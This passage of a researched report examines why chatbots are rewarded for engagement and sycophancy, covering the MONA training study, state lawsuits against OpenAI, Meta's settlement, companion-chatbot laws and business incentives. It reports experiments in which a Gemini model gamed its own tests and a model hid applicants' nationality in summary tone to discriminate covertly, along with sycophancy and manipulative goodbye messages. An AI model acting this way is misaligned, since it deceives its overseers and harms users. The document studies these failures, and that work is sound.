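The proof concerns the best possible strategy, and real training might not find it. Williams and colleagues, for example, found no significant rise in harm with longer horizons, though that evidence is weak. Short horizons can also reward bad influence. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system rewarded only for clicks will choose it.

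The system could instead be judged by the person's preferences at a different time, but Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find problems with all of them. Using the person's final preferences gives the system the most freedom to manipulate them, and later ratings and regret surveys come close to using final preferences. Using the initial preferences can trap people in views they would have outgrown. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the user once endorsed them.

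The most cautious target allows an action only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, that rules out doing anything. Carroll and colleagues still leave open the possibility of useful assistants, because people help each other without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

Some safety researchers prefer to train AI on immediate rewards and have an overseer judge the later consequences. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent so that each action earns only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an early action for rewards that arrive after later actions. With MONA, the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that produces a reward several steps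 later, unless the overseer thinks the first step is a good idea.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass, and its code was often wrong. With MONA, it earned a lower reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

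Another experiment used artificial loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the difference to reject the English applicant. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

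The protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on results. They passed each summary to a separate, fixed model and rewarded the summary according to that model's decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the method used by Liang and colleagues. When an outcome determines the reward, an agent can find ways to produce it that no overseer would approve.

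The two methods address different failures. Hindsight simulation targets a single misleading answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy, because one flattering reply can win the overseer's approval immediately. MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that advice may no longer hold.

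MONA covers only what happens in training. If a company later chose among MONA-trained models by how often users returned, it would be selecting for long-term influence again.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

Critics can also object that training a system for someone's long-term well-being is paternalistic. A developer has to decide what counts as a better life, and the assistant then pushes people towards it, perhaps by refusing the reassurance they asked for. Measuring the results could require intrusive records of what people do after a conversation.

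Anderson and colleagues answer that the well-being mode would be optional and that users would know what it was meant to achieve. If the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, using the user's own stated goals. The user could then overrule it or switch the mode off. Follow-up surveys would be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that engagement metrics already shape people's long-term behaviour without anyone checking the effects.

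Letting people choose the mode answers the charge of coercion fairly well, but Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. They want outsiders to be able to audit these features. Choice also limits how much good the mode can do, since many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. Those most at risk from flattery may be among the least likely to choose the mode.

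Consent also doesn't remove the incentive that worries Carroll and colleagues. A coach rewarded for its users' progress could help them achieve more or persuade them to aim lower. One rewarded for low regret could improve their decisions or convince them that things had turned out for the best. Recording people's goals at the start would make such persuasion easier to detect, but people sometimes have good reasons to change their goals. If Alice asks the assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food and later asks for a burger, her right to overrule it means that her later request always overrides her earlier one.

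### Which proposals survive?

The objection about changing preferences is strongest when the reward depends on what users later feel or do. It applies to retention surrogates, satisfaction surveys and regret scores, even if users have agreed to take part. It is weaker when the reward depends on facts outside the user's mind, such as whether a television has 8K resolution or a student passes a written exam, because a chatbot or tutor can't produce those results through persuasion or flattery. If the user chose the goal, rewards based on such results also avoid much of the objection that they are paternalistic.

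They remain risky for agents that take many steps. The loan decisions had a correct answer, and the model still learned to reach it by secretly discriminating. For tasks with many steps, the evidence for far-sighted approval is stronger, though it comes only from small experiments. Far-sighted approval also avoids the sample-size problem, because an overseer can judge each step immediately.

Surveys and other delayed measures are easier to defend as evidence about finished models than as training rewards. A company that uses them to compare a few versions a year puts much less optimisation pressure on them than one that trains on them directly, and can feasibly use groups of 6,400. The same objections apply less strongly to release checks, because these rule out particular behaviour without rewarding a model for making anyone's life better by the company's standards.

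Personal advice is the hardest case. When a user asks whether to leave a marriage, a grader has no correct answer to check the reply against, an overseer may foresee the consequences no better than the user, and the decision may rightly change what the user wants. It is probably safest to reward things a grader can check in the reply itself, such as whether it is honest about the risks and mentions the other person's side, though a reply can do all this and still turn out to be bad advice.

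## Can law, business models or company rules change what is rewarded?

Researchers can design a better reward signal, but a company may not use it if fewer users return as a result and nobody outside the company can see the benefit. Courts, legislators and critics have therefore tried to change companies' incentives by making harmful engagement more costly or by changing who can approve a release. These measures affect a chatbot's behaviour only if they lead the company to change the rewards used in training or how it chooses between finished models.

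### The investigation of OpenAI

In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents as part of an investigation by a coalition of states. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, counts 42 attorneys general. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions only "several states", and none of the dozen attorneys general the agency contacted had replied.

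The subpoena covers advertising, user engagement and retention, and the treatment of minors and older people. The Wall Street Journal's list, which Goddard (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, also includes "model sycophancy". Together, records on retention and sycophancy could show whether anyone at OpenAI knowingly accepted more sycophancy to increase retention.

OpenAI had filed for a stock market listing days earlier. A company selling shares has to warn investors about serious legal risks, which gives it a financial reason to reduce them. But it also has to convince investors that it will keep growing. OpenAI said it would respond to the inquiry "constructively".

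By mid-October the coalition had not sued as a group. Any useful evidence may take years to become public. The states filed their case against Meta in 2023, and it reached trial in August 2026. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, that case relied heavily on internal research the states obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over documents.

### What the lawsuits against OpenAI claim

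On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers. They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and has given dangerous medical advice. They also cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence.

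Florida had already sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that British Columbia sued in September and that OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. California's courts are handling many of the private cases together.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

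These are allegations, and OpenAI can still contest them. Even if the states win, they may not change how the company trains its models. If OpenAI lost on misleading safety claims, it could comply by making more modest claims and warning every user that ChatGPT might flatter them, without changing its reward signals. A claim of negligent design is a more direct challenge, because it concerns whether the company took reasonable care in making the product, whatever it told people.

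### What juries decided about social media

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting child safety on its platforms, in violation of the state's consumer protection law. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies’ accountability* describes the Los Angeles verdict as the first by a jury to hold social media companies liable on such grounds for addictive platforms that harmed someone's mental health.

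The Los Angeles jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube's owner, Google, for the rest. Both companies disagreed with the verdict, and Google planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

The verdict shows that a jury can treat the pursuit of engagement as a design fault, but it is weak evidence of how much social media harms people in general. The jurors had to decide whether the platforms had probably harmed one woman. The Daily Journal reports that they split 10–2 on negligence, which is enough in a California civil case. Their finding is compatible with experiments in which leaving Facebook or Instagram improved people's well-being only slightly on average.

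In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay over half a billion dollars more and to change features the court considered harmful. Radsch says in *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design* that this appears to be the first ruling that a platform is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. She argues that such cases make it harder for platforms to rely on Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. That defence is probably even weaker for a chatbot's developer, because the developer's own model writes the replies.

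### What Meta agreed to change

Later that month, Meta settled with nearly every state, eight days into a federal trial. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its main competitors accept similar terms. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day.

The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about 1.4% of Facebook's 2020 revenue, and its revenue has grown a great deal since. Meta owes the same amount however its ranking formula changes, so the payments don't make an extra minute of use less profitable. The restrictions on use do more to change the incentive to increase use.

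By default, teenagers will be able to use Instagram and Facebook for two hours a day and won't have access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits. If competitors adopt similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour.

Suppose three teenagers normally use the apps for 30, 90 and 180 minutes a day, and a new ranking formula makes each want to stay 20% longer.

| Daily limit | Total use with the old formula | Total use with the new formula | Gain for Meta |
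|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 minutes | 360 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Two hours | 240 minutes | 264 minutes | 24 minutes |
| One hour | 150 minutes | 156 minutes | 6 minutes |

In this example, the two-hour limit removes 60% of the benefit of the more engaging formula, and the one-hour limit removes 90%. A limit on use can therefore weaken the incentive without anyone having to define which content is too engaging. But Meta would prefer the more engaging formula even with a limit, because it would still gain time from users below the limit.

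The settlement lets engagement ranking continue, although teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. It also doesn't restrict infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user scrolls down. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote critics who say that it relies too heavily on parents and leaves the default algorithm in place. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn't* argues that Meta avoided a drastic redesign. But Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, points out that the settlement includes protections that lawmakers had long wanted but been unable to require.

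An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore not learn whether the changes work, even if regulators do.

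### Laws on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must also remind the child to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

A company can easily prove that it showed a reminder, but a child who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see one. Reminders are also easy to dismiss. The one OpenAI voluntarily introduced in 2025 asked whether it was a good time for a break and had a "Keep chatting" button. The California law doesn't stop a company from training its chatbot to get users to press that button.

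An early version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use. Legislators dropped this provision, which would have been difficult to apply. A tutor that persuades a student to do another exercise is also encouraging more use, and in the Taipei programming course greater engagement seems to have helped students learn.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, instead targets particular techniques used on minors, including excessive praise meant to prolong use and expressions of loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. An inspector could check for expressions of loneliness or guilt by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit of goodbyes, but deciding how much praise is excessive would be harder. A company could also replace a guilt-based message with a hint that the companion has one more thing to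 say, which was more effective in the same researchers' experiment.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would prohibit providers of human-like AI services from making users' dependence, or the replacement of their social lives, a design goal. Regulating a company's purpose comes closer to the source of the problem, but purpose is hard to prove. A company that chooses models by return rate can say it is looking for the most useful one, and may even believe this while accidentally selecting for attachment.

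A regulator could avoid proving intent by asking which metrics the company used to train the model and choose releases, and how much each one counted. It could then compare versions of the model that the company accepted with those it rejected. The regulator would need access to internal records for this. The June subpoena might provide that access for one company, but a break reminder does not.

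### Advertising, subscriptions and usage fees

A company's business model affects how much it gains from a longer conversation. Suppose each reply costs a chatbot company 1 cent to produce. It could earn 2 cents per reply from advertising, charge a business customer 3 cents per reply, or charge a subscriber $20 a month regardless of use. The table compares a problem solved in three replies with one that takes ten, leaving out the subscriber's monthly fee because it is the same in both cases.

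| Source of income | Three replies | Ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 3 cents profit | 10 cents profit |
| Usage fee | 6 cents profit | 20 cents profit |
| Subscription | 3 cents cost | 10 cents cost |

Advertising and usage fees both reward longer conversations. But a business that pays by use sees the extra cost on its bill and may change supplier if a competitor can do the work in fewer replies. Someone using a free chatbot loses only time, and may not notice.

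The subscription rewards the shorter conversation, which costs the company 7 cents less, unless the longer one makes the subscriber sufficiently more likely to renew. Raising the chance of a $20 renewal by just 0.35 percentage points would bring in enough expected income to cover the difference.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers. In a statement about the June subpoena, it also said that it had banned ads that target children, according to ABC News. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay ad-free, arguing that ads would create an incentive to optimise for engagement, although the most useful conversation might be a short one.

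OpenAI's promise about answers addresses the risk that a chatbot will recommend an advertiser's product, but not the incentive to bring people back so that they see more advertisements. Anthropic's policy removes that incentive, but the company still needs people and businesses to keep paying for Claude.

There is little evidence that selling advertising, or choosing not to, changes how a company's model behaves. ChatGPT carried no advertisements when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update or declared its "Code Orange", so advertising can't explain either event. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning, although Anthropic didn't sell advertising. Among companion apps that manipulated users who said goodbye, the apps with the highest and lowest rates of manipulation both carried advertisements.

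Advertising may still make the problem worse. To find out, researchers would need to know whether OpenAI gave engagement more weight, in training or in choosing releases, once visits brought in advertising revenue. Comparing ChatGPT's behaviour before and after it began showing advertisements wouldn't answer the question, because OpenAI changed its models many times over the same period.

### Who decides, and what they are paid for

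A company can change how it assesses its staff without changing its business model. Georgetown Law (2025) proposes that AI companies consider safety outcomes when assessing employees and leaders, and ensure that executives' pay doesn't reward sycophantic designs that increase retention at the expense of safety. It also recommends that companies separate safety decisions from efforts to maximise revenue, and publish who authorised each release.

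Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory gives more support to removing executives' bonuses for user retention than to adding bonuses for safety. A bonus for a low sycophancy score would encourage executives to improve that score, perhaps while neglecting forms of dependence that the test misses. Removing a bonus tied to the number of daily users would weaken the pressure for engagement without requiring a good measure of safety. The effect might be modest, though, because executives who own shares would still profit from growth.

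Separating the decisions could have mattered in April 2025, when positive results from users outweighed some testers' doubts about GPT-4o. A reviewer whose pay didn't depend on growth might have given the doubts more weight. But the reviewer would need the power to stop a release, and could become too cautious if they were blamed for every harm but got no credit for a useful product. Georgetown Law suggests checking whether such reviews have real influence by asking how often they override commercial priorities.

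Georgetown Law also proposes auditing training data for implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery. This could reveal problems like rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings. To detect the effects of choosing which model to release by how often users return, an auditor would also need the test results of the candidates the company rejected.

Without outside checks, companies may choose measures that make them look good. Georgetown Law criticises OpenAI for reporting selected mental health figures without detailing its method, and for warning that later figures might not be comparable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) had earlier criticised OpenAI for publishing only summaries of how it had fixed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and for not having the fixes independently verified.

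None of these proposals comes with evidence that it has made a chatbot less sycophantic. Georgetown Law expects few companies to adopt them voluntarily, because they may conflict with how the companies make money, so it also addresses them to policymakers and law enforcers.

### If competitors don't follow

A company that restricts engagement on its own may lose users to one that doesn't. After its settlement, Meta argued that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in its competitors facing the same limits, but the argument is plausible. It could also apply to chatbots, since many people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred a sycophantic chatbot, and some ChatGPT users tried to rebuild GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI likewise says it wants policies that apply "to the entire AI industry".

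Meta's settlement is meant to solve this problem by making its stricter limits take effect only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations through their own settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. Platformer calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies would all do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. That may be too optimistic, because if every platform limits use, none loses users to a less restricted competitor, but all of them may lose advertising revenue. They might then prefer no limits at all, in which case only a law or the threat of further lawsuits would get them to agree.

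The settlement also lets the stricter limits end if a new competitor has at least five million teenage users and keeps them for 30 minutes a day over four consecutive months. But the new app must work like existing social media apps, so a companion chatbot might not count. A teenager who reached the limit on Instagram could then spend the rest of the evening talking to a chatbot.
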